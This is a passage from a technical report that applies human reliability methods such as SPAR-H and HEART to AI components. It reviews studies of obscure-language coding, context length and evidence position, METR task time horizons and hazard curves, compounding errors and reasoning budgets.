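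*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 80 problems in five obscure programming languages and gave them full documentation. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with up to five attempts and error messages after each one. Adding three solved examples to the prompt improved accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

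The type of failure also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote syntactically valid programs, though many did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. These two kinds of failure need different remedies, as with CREAM's control modes.

Models may also do worse in these languages because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Most human programmers would also do worse in Brainfuck than in Python. The result also depends on which tools the model may use. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that the strongest agents, when they had tools, wrote programs in a familiar language that generated the unfamiliar code. An expert can likewise turn a strange problem into a familiar one, and this strategy could remove much of the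 effect of unfamiliarity.

### Estimating distance from the training data

A plant keeps records of each operator's training, so an analyst can check whether a crew has practised a scenario. Most AI developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect measures.

Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code repositories for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 86 for Befunge-98. These counts separate common languages from obscure ones, but they are a poor predictor of how models rank across the obscure ones. The best score was higher in Befunge-98 (11.2%) than in Brainfuck (6.2%), which has over 20 times as many repositories. Models also solved a few problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 repositories, but none in Whitespace, which has 125.

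When the training data are public, researchers can search them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, in one large public training collection. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) counted how often short word sequences from a statement occur in an open collection. The counts correlated strongly with perplexity, a measure that rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. This is useful because engineers can often calculate perplexity without seeing the training data. The model's internal signals distinguished true statements from false ones less well as the statements became less familiar.

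The share of exam questions found leaked on the web doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy will drop when the questions are reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares the two and treats them as matching. But accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, although the leak rate was 12.7% for professional subjects, which include law, and 22% to 67% for the topics closest to ethics.

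### Predicting errors without the right answers

A model's confidence is the easiest warning sign to collect. The study of ten input changes measured how well confidence, meaning the probability a model gave its answer, separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence scored 0.91 for facts in another language but only 0.54, barely better than chance, for prices in another currency format. Signals from the parts of the model that produce the answer did better on most tasks, but using them requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of how it solves the task.

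*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many shift detectors, which flag unusual inputs, detect unusual internal features or low confidence, not whether the input comes from a different source. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the model will fail, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this link on radar images with 50 versions of a model. For each version, it compared accuracy with the share of images the version placed close to its training data. Only one dataset showed a statistically significant correlation, of at most 0.36, which would explain about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The test compared versions of one model on the same images, so it doesn't rule out that detectors can distinguish a mild shift from a severe one.

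Agreement between models is a more promising way to estimate accuracy on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) builds on the finding that, when models' accuracies on old and new data follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree follow the same line. Engineers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, fit the line, and use it to convert a model's old accuracy into an estimate of its new one. When the accuracies don't follow a line, the agreement rates don't either, so engineers can also tell when the estimate is unreliable. However, the method requires several models, and someone deploying a single commercial model may not have others to compare it with.

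*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead adds a second, more general model, because estimates based only on the model under test become less reliable as its inputs change. The second model could still fail on the same inputs as the first. Having people mark 300 of the new cases is a more direct check. This would estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 3 points, but it can only be done after the new inputs have started to arrive.

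## Context length and the position of information

Context length is the number of tokens in a model's context. Adding text can raise the failure rate even when the question and the right answer stay the same. The closest conditions in HEART are channel overload (up to ×6) and a low signal-to-noise ratio (up to ×10).

### How a model reads its context

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next.

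As a much simplified example, suppose the relevant passage scores ten times as high as any other passage. Among 10 other passages it gets half the total attention weight, but among 1,000 it gets about 1%. Real models have many sets of attention weights and can learn to make them far more selective, so more text doesn't have to dilute the evidence this much.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why more text leads to more errors:

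- A longer text is more likely to contain passages that resemble the answer.
- Evidence that shares few words with the question is harder to find in a longer text.
- Models may use information at the start or end of a text better than information in the middle.
- Very long texts may be rare in training, which would make a long context a kind of distribution shift.

### Evidence in the middle of the context

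*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. The researchers kept the questions the same and varied the number of passages and the position of the one with the answer.

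These are the accuracies of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), an OpenAI model of the time:

| Passages | Average length | Answer in first passage | Answer in a middle passage | Answer in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,476 tokens | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,946 tokens | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,419 tokens | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

Position mattered more than length here. Tripling the number of passages lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer came first, while moving the answer from the first of 20 passages to the tenth lowered it by over 21 points. The model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without any passages, so it did slightly worse with 20 passages and the answer in the middle than with none.

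The effect varied widely between models. Moving the answer from first to tenth position multiplied the odds of failure by 2.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), but only by 1.1 for Anthropic's Claude-1.3, which was the less accurate of the two when the answer came first.

Some results suggest that training is a cause. Flan-UL2, a model with a different architecture, was almost unaffected by the answer's position on texts within its training length of 2,048 tokens (a difference of 1.9 points between the best and worst positions). On longer texts, it too did worse when the answer was in the middle.

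*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss of information in the middle of long contexts to training that doesn't teach a model that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on questions whose answers depended on short segments within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and they report that this significantly reduced the loss. If they are right, a multiplier for position depends on how a particular model was trained, and the next version of that model may need a different one.

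### Weak matches and near misses

A common test of long contexts is to hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and ask about it. Many models score almost perfectly, but the question often repeats words from the needle, so the model only has to match them.

The benchmark in *NOLIMA* (2025) removes most of this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model must use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki. The question and needle stay the same while the surrounding text grows.

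Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) criticises this design because 72.4% of the pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge and matching together. The objection applies more to the error rate in a short context than to the change in that rate with length, since the knowledge required is the same at every length.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with needles (planted passages that answer a question) that ranged from close to loose matches for the question. Models usually succeeded even with loose matches in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster on loose matches than on close ones. Match quality and length therefore interact, which a separate multiplier for each would not capture.

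Chroma also added near misses to the text, which resembled the answer but didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a near miss gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single near miss lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Some near misses lowered accuracy more than others, so their number alone wouldn't fully predict the error rate.

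When they failed to answer correctly, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as errors in the accuracy score, but an engineer whose system passes unanswered questions to a person might count only the wrong answers as failures.

All 18 models were better at finding the needle when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the irrelevant text around it, which left that text's length and topic unchanged. Chroma had expected the needle to stand out more in coherent text and has no explanation for the result.

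Chroma makes software for finding relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. But it published its code, and its tests involved 194,480 calls to models, far more trials than researchers could run in any control-room study.

### Length without the search

In all of these tests, the model has to find the evidence before using it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove this search step. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then placed the evidence first, up to 30,000 tokens of filler next, and the question last. In a separate prompt, they also asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word.

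The experiments used several kinds of filler. Essays might distract the model, while blank spaces should distract it much less. A third version masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, though the evidence and question were still 30,000 positions apart. Another put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler. The no-filler column comes from the essay experiment.

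| Task | No filler | Essays | Spaces | Masked filler | Spaces before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 96.0% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 77.0% |
| Math word problems | 87.8% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| Exam questions | 63.2% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
| Write a short program | 57.3% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 7.3% | 39.0% |

The exam questions are the clearest evidence that a longer context can lower accuracy even when the model can still recite the question. Llama could recite 97% of them exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy was 24 points lower with the essays. The evidence from the addition task is less clear because exact recitation also fell, from 100% to 83%.

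Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance. Their experiments show that failure to find the evidence can't fully explain the decline, but they don't completely isolate length. A model that can recite the evidence when asked may still not use it properly when asked only for an answer. Thousands of consecutive spaces are also an odd input, probably rare in training data. On two of the four tasks, masked filler hurt performance more than essays did, which shouldn't happen if distraction simply added to the harm from length.

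Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With no filler, Mistral-7B, the other small model, solved between 64.2% and 70.6% of math problems across the four experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems, 3 on programming, 1 on the exam questions and none on addition. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the math problems. But a Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions, which have four options each. Since guessing would give about 25%, the model may have refused to answer or used the wrong format. The paper also gives identical Claude figures for addition and programming, which is probably a copying error.

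*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), as its title indicates, attributes failures to difficulty finding the evidence. It adapts NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. This can help distinguish a model that missed the evidence from one that found it but reasoned badly. Its conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Du and colleagues, who deliberately made the evidence as easy to find as possible.

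### Converting accuracy into multipliers

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of two small open models at several context lengths on two long-context tasks, NoLiMa and QA-1 from the RULER benchmark. In QA-1, the model answers a question about a set of documents.

For Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa, accuracy falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. The error rate therefore rises from 63.3% to 82.8%, an error ratio of 1.31. The odds of failure rise from 63.3/36.7, or 1.72, to 82.8/17.2, or 4.81, an odds ratio of 2.8. The same calculation for every length gives:

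| Tokens | NoLiMa accuracy | Error ratio | Odds ratio | QA-1 accuracy | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7% | 1 | 1 | 86.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 32.9% | 1.06 | 1.18 | 82.4% | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 16,000 | 27.2% | 1.15 | 1.55 | 80.8% | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| 32,000 | 17.2% | 1.31 | 2.79 | 77.0% | 1.69 | 1.90 |
| 64,000 | not tested | | | 71.4% | 2.10 | 2.54 |

At 32,000 tokens, QA-1 has the larger error ratio but NoLiMa has the larger odds ratio, so which task is more affected by length depends on the measure. NoLiMa's error ratio cannot exceed 1.58 because the model already fails 63.3% of the time in the shortest context.

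A single curve of error ratios would not fit both tasks. Odds ratios would roughly fit one curve up to 16,000 tokens, but the tasks diverge after that. The gap is much larger for the other model, Qwen3-4B, whose odds ratio at 32,000 tokens is 1.9 on QA-1 and 10.6 on NoLiMa. An engineer who applied the 1.9 to NoLiMa would predict 19% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 4%.

The result is more encouraging on QA-1 alone, where each doubling of the context multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.26 for both models. Over the four doublings from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, this gives the measured odds ratio of 2.5. However, both models come from the same developer, and the rule doesn't extend to GPT-4o, a stronger model. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same task, and its odds ratio over the same range is only 1.3.

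The odds ratios vary even more across the problems that Du and colleagues lengthened with essays. For Llama with 30,000 tokens of essays, the odds ratio for errors is 2.3 on math problems, 2.7 on exam questions and 12.5 on programming. It is about 190 on addition, but that figure depends on an error rate of only 4% without the essays.

### Which effects remain in newer models

The position effect is the least certain to still hold. Chroma tried 11 needle positions and found no notable difference between them. Models may have improved since 2023, but the test was also easier in one respect. The text around Chroma's needle was mostly irrelevant, whereas Liu and colleagues surrounded the answer with the closest wrong passages they could find. In another of Chroma's tests, models had to copy a run of repeated words with one odd word in it. They placed the odd word correctly more often when it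 came early, especially in long runs.

Weak matches, near misses and long chat histories still caused errors in the leading models of mid-2025. Chroma compared answers based on full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with answers based on only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved their results on both versions, but a gap remained. The comparison measures the combined effect of length, the need to search and the number of near misses, because all three change at once.

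OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests. The 2026 results for the Qwen models show that context length still matters for small open models, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current commercial models, where an engineer would have to measure it again.

### Comparison with workload and interfaces

Liu and colleagues compare the position effect to one in human memory, in which people remember the first and last items of a list best. The resemblance may be superficial, because people have to recall the list without seeing it, while the model still has access to all of the text. A control-room operator using a long written procedure is a closer match, since the operator can reread earlier pages.

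HEART's channel overload concerns information that arrives too fast, which has no obvious counterpart for a model that receives a whole document at once.

The low signal-to-noise ratio is a better match, and the experiments by Du and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its effect because the essays and the spaces were equally long. For Llama, the odds of failure were higher with essays than with spaces by a factor of 1.2 on exam questions, 1.3 on math problems, 3.2 on programming and 7.5 on addition. The same noise clearly had very different effects on different tasks. These factors aren't directly comparable to HEART's ×10, which is a maximum and applies to the probability of failure instead of the odds.

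Context length also gives some support to Bellay and colleagues' comparison with fatigue, since text accumulates during a long conversation until a new one begins.

### Context length as a factor

Context length meets one requirement for a useful multiplier, because an engineer can count the tokens before a run and set a limit. An experimenter can also vary it while keeping the question fixed. In ordinary use, its effect is harder to separate from those of other conditions, since longer contexts often come with longer tasks, in which errors can accumulate.

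A single multiplier for context length would not be stable, because the effect depends on the model, the task and what the added text contains. More text can even reduce failures if it includes something the model needs. In an invented example, a search system supplies 20 passages, which include the answer 80% of the time, and the model uses the answer correctly in 75% of those cases, so it succeeds 60% of the time. With 50 passages, the answer is there 90% of the time but the model uses it correctly in only 68% of those cases, so it succeeds 61% of the time. A multiplier based on length alone would reflect only the fall from 75% to 68% and make the shorter context look better.

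Liu and colleagues found a similarly small gain with real searches. Supplying 50 passages instead of 20 improved accuracy by about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. They suggest moving the most relevant passages towards the start or supplying fewer passages overall.

Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain comes from shortening the context. The method works only if the model copies the right text. Automatic shortening can also remove text the model needs. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a tool that compresses prompts lowered accuracy on QA-1 from 71.4% to 46.6% at 64,000 tokens.

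An engineer could still use length as a factor by measuring how the failure rate on the component's own task changes with length, separately for each kind of added text, such as unrelated material, material on the same topic and near misses. The engineer would know the exact token count before each run but would have to estimate the mix of material, perhaps from a search system's relevance scores. Near misses would be the hardest to estimate because they score almost as well as the evidence.

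## Task length and reasoning budget

SPAR-H rates available time by comparing the time a crew has with the time its task needs. For an AI component, task length corresponds to the time needed, and the reasoning budget corresponds to the time available. The two need separate treatment because a model can fail a long task with most of its budget unused, or run out of budget on a short one.

### How METR measures task length

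METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's web page tracking the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts.

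METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(odds of failure) = a + b × log₂(task length)

On this curve, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, so METR's method assumes a constant odds ratio for length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%.

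METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could share them. It also checks whether each agent had enough tokens, so the curve should mostly reflect task length rather than a shortage of budget.

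On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range the odds of failure rise from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 4 to the power 1/3.42, or about 1.5.

### Ord's constant hazard

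The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its 50% horizon acts as a half-life, and its success rate halves each time the task grows by that length. Doubling the task length therefore squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

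Ord suggested that this pattern may occur because a long task is a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, with little chance of repairing an earlier mistake.

The proposal predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, this gives 19 minutes, close to METR's 15. But for Opus 4.5 it gives 93 minutes, compared with METR's 27.

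The difference is even larger when expressed as an error rate. If Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard with the same half-life, it would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 20%. The table compares failure rates under different curves, all set to pass through 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
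| 27 minutes | 6.3% | 15% | 20% |
| 93 minutes | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 75% | 65% | 60% |

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape, to the constant-hazard model. If the shape is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the chance rises. Ord withdrew his proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Hamilton found shapes of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and every model's shape was significantly below 1.

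Even the new curve doesn't fit Opus 4.5 well. A shape of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord expected Hamilton's fit to give Opus 4.5 a lower shape than other models, and was puzzled when it came out close to theirs.

The two horizons for Opus 4.5 are read from a fitted logistic curve, so they aren't evidence that the logistic form is right. Hamilton found that the logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the choice of curve matters most where there is hardly any data. A constant hazard puts Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while METR's curve puts it at about 7 seconds. According to Ord, the Weibull fit gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as the logistic fit does. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Analysts therefore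 can't establish an error rate below 1% by extending any of these curves.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A curve fitted across many tasks can't establish that the hazard falls as an agent works through a single task. If the hazard did fall, an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks of any length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent succeeds at 71.7% of one-hour tasks overall. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, squaring that rate would give its success rate on two-hour tasks, 51%. The actual rate is 56%, because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer. A researcher who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the hazard falls with time.

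Mixing hard and easy tasks also makes the effect of length look smaller. Going from one hour to two multiplies the odds of failure by 3.0 on hard tasks and by 2.1 on easy ones, but by slightly less than 2.0 when the two are combined. An odds ratio taken from METR's curve may therefore understate the effect of lengthening any particular task.

Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that the same curve of success rate against task length could come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* for METR's type of curve when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for Opus 4.5.

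Tasks of similar length seem to differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would succeed on only about 1 task in 64.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, four runs on a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run on an equally demanding four-hour task. The 50% horizon for four successes should then be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over models. If anything, this suggests that the hazard rises within a task.

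Zhao's own tests give some support to the same conclusion but don't settle it. Comparisons between separately launched runs gave a rising average hazard for all five of the most capable models in METR's original data. In the newer data this held for three of the five models Zhao could test, and in a different analysis restricted to tasks with measured human times it held for none of ten. The tests also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data would look the same if two-hour tasks were more than twice as demanding for an AI as one-hour tasks. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, but the point about mixtures is easy to check by hand.

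### Whether one odds ratio fits all models and lengths

An odds ratio of 1.5 per doubling of task length doesn't hold everywhere, and other estimates are higher. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the horizon measure, reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.0. Zhao's fits for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, imply 2.1 and 2.2.

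Some of these differences may be noise. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the original figures for Opus 4.5, and a refit could change the 1.5.

The ratio also seems to vary with task length for the same model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An odds ratio per doubling would be close to 1 in the flat region and higher outside it.

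OpenAI's figures on its own research work allow a rough check outside METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents working alone in 2026:

| Human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Odds ratio for failure, per doubling | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. With a constant hazard, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the square of the rate on the shorter ones, or 21% in October, which is again too low. The odds ratios are surprisingly close to those from METR's tasks, given how different the work is.

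The kind of work mattered more than a doubling of task length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The odds of failure differ by a factor of 11, which is about the effect of five doublings of task length at October's rate. The harder kind of work may also take longer, so length might explain part of the difference.

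The nominal failure rate carries over less well than the odds ratio. Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and companies may define success differently. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

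### Limits of the newer measurements

METR has added many models to its tracker since Opus 4.5, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As of August 2026, the latest addition was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May. METR added a notice at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The estimates became very uncertain even before that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Few tasks are too hard for such a model, so the data barely limit how much further the curve could extend. METR had already enlarged its suite in January, which lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). But people had completed timed runs of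 only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, a failure rate that could not have been predicted from a time horizon measured on coding tasks.

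### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Ord explains his curve by treating a task as a chain of independent steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 69 steps in a row half the time. At 99.5% it completes 138, so halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones.

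Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when given the plan and all the knowledge they need, so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. Models still failed when simple tasks became longer, and the longer context was only part of the reason. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected.

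Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, breaks the assumption that steps are independent. It can affect the failure rate only of tasks that can survive a mistake, because a task that a single mistake ruins has already failed by the time a second becomes more likely.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the error rate is 1% per step, and a final check can repair only one mistake. If the steps are independent, the task fails 9% of the time. If the first mistake raises the error rate of later steps to 5%, the task fails 26% of the time. An engineer who measured the 1% on single steps and assumed the steps were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 3.

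The effect resembles dependence between tasks, which SPAR-H analysts treat as the exception. Dependence may be normal for a language model working through a long task with all its earlier output in context.

### Accuracy and the amount of reasoning

More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) measured accuracy against the length of reasoning in language models that take sound as input. The untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, gained no clear benefit from longer reasoning. With rewards for the quality of the reasoning itself, accuracy climbed to 76.5%. With a further penalty for overlong reasoning, it peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

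The same increase in budget therefore hurt one version of a model and helped another. The results come from short answers by specialised models from 2025, so we can probably infer little from the position of the peak about a coding agent that uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They counted a decline only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little on tasks that larger models are known to get wrong. The declines appeared on tasks that Gema and colleagues had built to provoke them, so the experiments show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

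A hypothetical example shows how both patterns could arise. Suppose each extra block of reasoning corrects 20% of the model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 80% whatever its starting point. Five blocks would raise accuracy from 50% to 73% on a harder task, but lower it from 95% to 84% on an easier one. A budget multiplier measured on the harder task would therefore wrongly predict fewer errors on the easier one.

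In 2026, METR ran a related test on agents, comparing gains with money spent instead of success with tokens. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and operating costs. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, though it calls that figure very uncertain.

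At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had no gains that held up when checked. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain, and the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. If the $3,300 estimate is for Opus 4.8, the model had gained about 1.3% by that point and only about 0.2 points more from any further spending. The agents also started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so further gains were hard to find.

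### The budget curve beside SPAR-H's steps

An invented agent shows what SPAR-H's steps for available time would require. Suppose it could solve 80% of its tasks with no limit on tokens. The solvable tasks need a median of 100,000 tokens, and about two-thirds of them need between 50,000 and 200,000. If 200,000 tokens is the nominal budget, the failure rates are:

| Token budget | Failure rate | Agent's multiplier | SPAR-H level | SPAR-H's multiplier |
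|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3.1 | Inadequate | failure certain |
| 100,000 | 60% | 1.8 | Barely adequate | 10 |
| 200,000 | 33% | 1 | Nominal | 1 |
| 400,000 | 22% | 0.67 | Extra | 0.1 |
| 800,000 | 20% | 0.62 | Expansive | 0.01 |

The two agree at the low end, where too little budget makes failure certain and a small increase makes it much less likely. They differ above the nominal level. Once nearly every solvable task has enough tokens, the agent's failure rate stays at about 20% because the remaining failures have other causes.

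SPAR-H's large reductions in failure rate would be about right for an agent that could solve 99.9% of its tasks given enough tokens. Doubling that agent's nominal budget would multiply its failure rate by 0.15, and quadrupling the budget would multiply it by 0.015. SPAR-H's reductions therefore suit a component that fails almost only by running out of time. In the audio experiment, the best model still failed 23% of the time at its peak, so a further tenfold reduction in its failure rate would have required 97.7% accuracy.

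SPAR-H also has no level at which extra time does harm, although Gema and colleagues found that it did on some tasks. A model that has settled on a wrong answer, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, may use a larger budget to justify it.

An engineer can tell which part of the curve a component is on from how many of its failed runs hit the limit. A larger budget may help if most did, but probably won't if most stopped early with a wrong result. The engineer sets the budget and so knows it before a run, but the number of tokens a task will need is harder to know. Someone has to estimate how long each new task would take a person, and human time is only a rough guide to token use. Past runs provide a direct measure, but an average over the successful ones will be too low because it leaves out the tasks that ran out of tokens.

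## Tools, faults and scaffolds

Human reliability methods rate people's equipment as well as the people themselves. SPAR-H, for example, includes a factor for the interface. An AI agent's equipment is its tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code, and its interface is the scaffold, which connects those tools to the model.

### What a scaffold does at each step

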